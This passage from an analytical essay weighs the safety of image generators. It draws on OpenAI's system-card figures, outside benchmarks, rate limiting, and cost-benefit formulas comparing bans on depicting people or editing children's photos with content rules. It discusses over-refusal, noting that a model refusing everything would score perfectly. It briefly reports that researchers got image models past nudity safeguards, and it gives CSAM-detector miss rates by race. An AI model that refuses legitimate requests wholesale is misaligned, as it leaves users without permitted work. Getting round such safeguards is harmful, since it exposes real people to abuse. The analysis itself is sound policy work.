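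OpenAI gives no over-refusal rate in its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, although it published several in March 2025. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better judgement and how much from refusing more, because a generator that refused every request would get a perfect score in both tests. The September results are encouraging in one respect, since the newer model drew acceptable pictures slightly more often than Images 2.0 (77.0% against 75.2%) and the system blocked slightly fewer prompts. Both differences were statistically significant, but they concern only prompts meant to cause trouble.

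OpenAI has since updated the model, and its *Deployment safety* lists a separate system card for Images 2.6, so the September results are not the company's latest.

Outside tests of other companies' models have produced much worse results. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* gives Google's Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 a rate of 40% on the T2ISafety benchmark. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's results of about 99%, because the prompts and the standard of safety were different. For example, both models did badly on violent and disturbing pictures, some of which their makers' rules may have allowed.

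The two models also failed differently. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter a prompt to produce a milder picture. Seedream tended either to block a request or to let it through, and the pictures that got past its filters were often highly toxic. A miss rate counts all failures equally, but a failure does less harm when the model has softened the picture.

### From test prompts to four billion images a week

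The 1.09% rate doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's four billion images a week, because OpenAI wrote the test prompts to cause violations and most users aren't trying to. If one request in 1,000 resembled the test prompts, about 44,000 unsafe images a week would reach users. If one in 100,000 did, about 440 would. OpenAI doesn't give the true share of such requests in either card.

The number of images also grew from just over three billion a week in early September to four billion by early November. When volume rises by a third, the error rate has to fall by a quarter to keep the weekly number of unsafe images from rising.

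A fixed set of prompts also can't measure how well safeguards work against people who change their approach after a failed attempt. In October 2026, researchers got recent image models from OpenAI and Google to produce nudity despite their safeguards, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). A low failure rate in a company's own test is therefore better evidence about casual misuse than about determined attackers.

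Providers can make a content rule harder to defeat, without forbidding more pictures, by limiting how often people can try. If each attempt had an independent 3.9% chance of success, an abuser would need 18 attempts for an even chance of getting one forbidden image. Without pauses, that might take an hour. Newsroom America reported that in November OpenAI began pausing access to ChatGPT for 24 hours when it catches someone looking for child sexual abuse material, with longer restrictions and possible account closure for repeated violations. If a similar pause followed every blocked attempt at an abusive edit, 18 attempts would take more than two weeks, and the provider would have 17 chances to close the account. An abuser could open more accounts, but that would take effort.

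### When a total ban does less harm than a content rule

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 requests for pictures of people, and assume for illustration that 1% are abusive. Suppose its content rule misses 3.9% of the abuse, as OpenAI's checks did in April 2026, and wrongly refuses 0.7% of legitimate requests, as OpenAI's system did on realistic prompts in March 2025. These rates come from different models and tests, so the result is only a rough guide.

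| Policy | Abusive images let through | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect ban on depicting people | 0 | 99,000 |
| Content rule | 39 | 693 |

The ban stops 39 more abusive images but also refuses 98,307 more legitimate requests. It does less harm overall only if one abusive image does more than about 2,500 times as much harm as refusing one legitimate request.

In general, let *a* be the share of requests that are abusive, *m* the share of abusive requests that the content rule misses, and *r* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly refuses. With *H* and *B* again standing for the harm of an abusive image and the benefit of a harmless one, a perfect ban is better when

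*H* ÷ *B* > (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*) ÷ (*a* × *m*).

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Abusive images let through | Legitimate requests refused by the content rule | Ratio above which the ban is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 693 | 2,500 |
| One request in 1,000 is abusive | 4 | 699 | 25,400 |
| One request in 10 is abusive | 390 | 630 | 230 |
| The rule misses 0.87% of abusive requests | 9 | 693 | 11,300 |
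| The rule misses half of them | 500 | 693 | 200 |
| The rule misses all of them | 1,000 | 693 | 98 |
| The rule wrongly refuses 14.4% of legitimate requests | 39 | 14,256 | 2,200 |

The 0.87% figure in the table is arguably a better reading of the April results. OpenAI's checks missed 3.9% of the violating images, but only 22% of the prompts produced one, so about 0.87% of prompts led to a violating image that the checks missed. The 3.9% figure applies better to an abuser who keeps rewording a request until the model draws what he wants, and then only has to get the image past the checks.

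A high over-refusal rate is a poor argument for choosing a total ban on depicting people over a content rule. A content rule that wrongly refuses one in seven legitimate requests for such images still allows the other six, while a ban refuses all seven. The rate matters a great deal when a provider is choosing between two content rules, and providers should still try to reduce it for their users' sake.

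The row where the rule misses everything applies to pictures whose harm isn't visible, such as the one of the woman in the bar. For these pictures, the result depends on how many requests hide a harmful motive. If one in 100 does, the ban appears clearly better, because a picture that gets someone fired is surely more than 98 times as bad as a novelty picture is good. If one in 100,000 does, that threshold rises to about 99,000, and the ban looks much worse. Nobody can measure this share from the images, because the abusive requests look the same as the innocent ones.

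A ban on depicting people also covers requests with very different risks. Suppose, again with invented counts, that 20,000 of the 100,000 requests are edits of uploaded photos and the other 80,000 are text prompts. The edits include 900 of the 1,000 abusive requests, and the text prompts include the remaining 100. Banning only the edits would be worthwhile at a ratio above about 540, but banning the text prompts would require a ratio above about 20,000. Someone who thinks an abusive image is 5,000 times as bad as a harmless one is good should therefore ban the edits and allow the text prompts. The total ban, which requires a ratio of 2,500, would also look justified to this person, but only because the benefit of banning the edits outweighs the harm of banning the text prompts.

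### The same calculation for edits of children's photos

If the provider bans only edits of children's photos, the ratio is again about 2,500 under the same assumptions. But the worst images this ban prevents are sexual images of real children, and the lost pictures are mostly things like birthday cards, for which the family still has the original photo. Many people who would reject a ban on depicting people at that ratio would accept this one.

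The assumptions matter more here, however, and some of them are doubtful.

| Assumption changed | Ratio above which a ban on editing children's photos is better |
|---|---|
| None | 2,500 |
| The ban relies on an age classifier as accurate as OpenAI's in 2025 | 4,850 |
| The content rule misses 0.52% of abusive edits | 19,000 |
| One edit in 10,000 is abusive | 255,000 |
| The content rule misses 38.7% of abusive edits | 250 |

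The second row includes errors in enforcing the ban. It assumes that one upload in five shows a child, and uses the classifier's 97% recall and the 22.4% upper limit for adults wrongly flagged. Those adults account for most of the added burden. The calculation ignores the few abusive edits of adults that the ban would also stop.

The 0.52% in the third row is Images 2.5's failure rate on sexual prompts in general. OpenAI runs extra evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, so its safeguards may do better for children. But the figure comes from a single failure, and OpenAI didn't report edits of uploaded photos separately, because it put "image-based requests" in the same mixed category as fabricated pictures of real people.

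Attempts at sexual abuse almost certainly make up less than 1% of edits to children's photos. Suppose one in 100 of OpenAI's four billion weekly images is an edit of a child's photo. If 1% of those edits were attempts at sexual abuse, there would be 400,000 attempts a week, or about 21 million a year. In 2025, NCMEC received somewhat more than 30,000 reports, from all companies, of users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a prompt. People were making fewer images then, companies miss some attempts, and one report can cover several, but these factors could hardly explain a gap of several hundredfold. If one edit in 10,000 is abusive, the ratio is about 255,000. Some people would still choose the ban because they don't think any number of birthday cards could make up for one sexual image of a child, though others would point out that the same reasoning could justify banning cameras.

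The last row uses the worst result OpenAI has published for its new CSAM detector, which it tested on material from past cases through a partnership with NCMEC. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the detector's main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children and missed 38.7%. It caught 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported.

If a provider relied on this detector alone, a ban would be worthwhile at a ratio of about 250 for Black children and between about 630 and 1,000 for the others. A provider that used only the average miss rate would therefore underestimate how much a ban would benefit Black children. A generator would have other checks, so its final miss rate should be lower than the detector's. The test images may also differ from what people upload, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that American racial categories don't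 measure what someone looks like.

Whether they would gain that much depends on the age classifier that enforces the ban. If the classifier also missed Black children more often than others, part of the same gap would remain. OpenAI didn't break down its 2025 results for that classifier by race.
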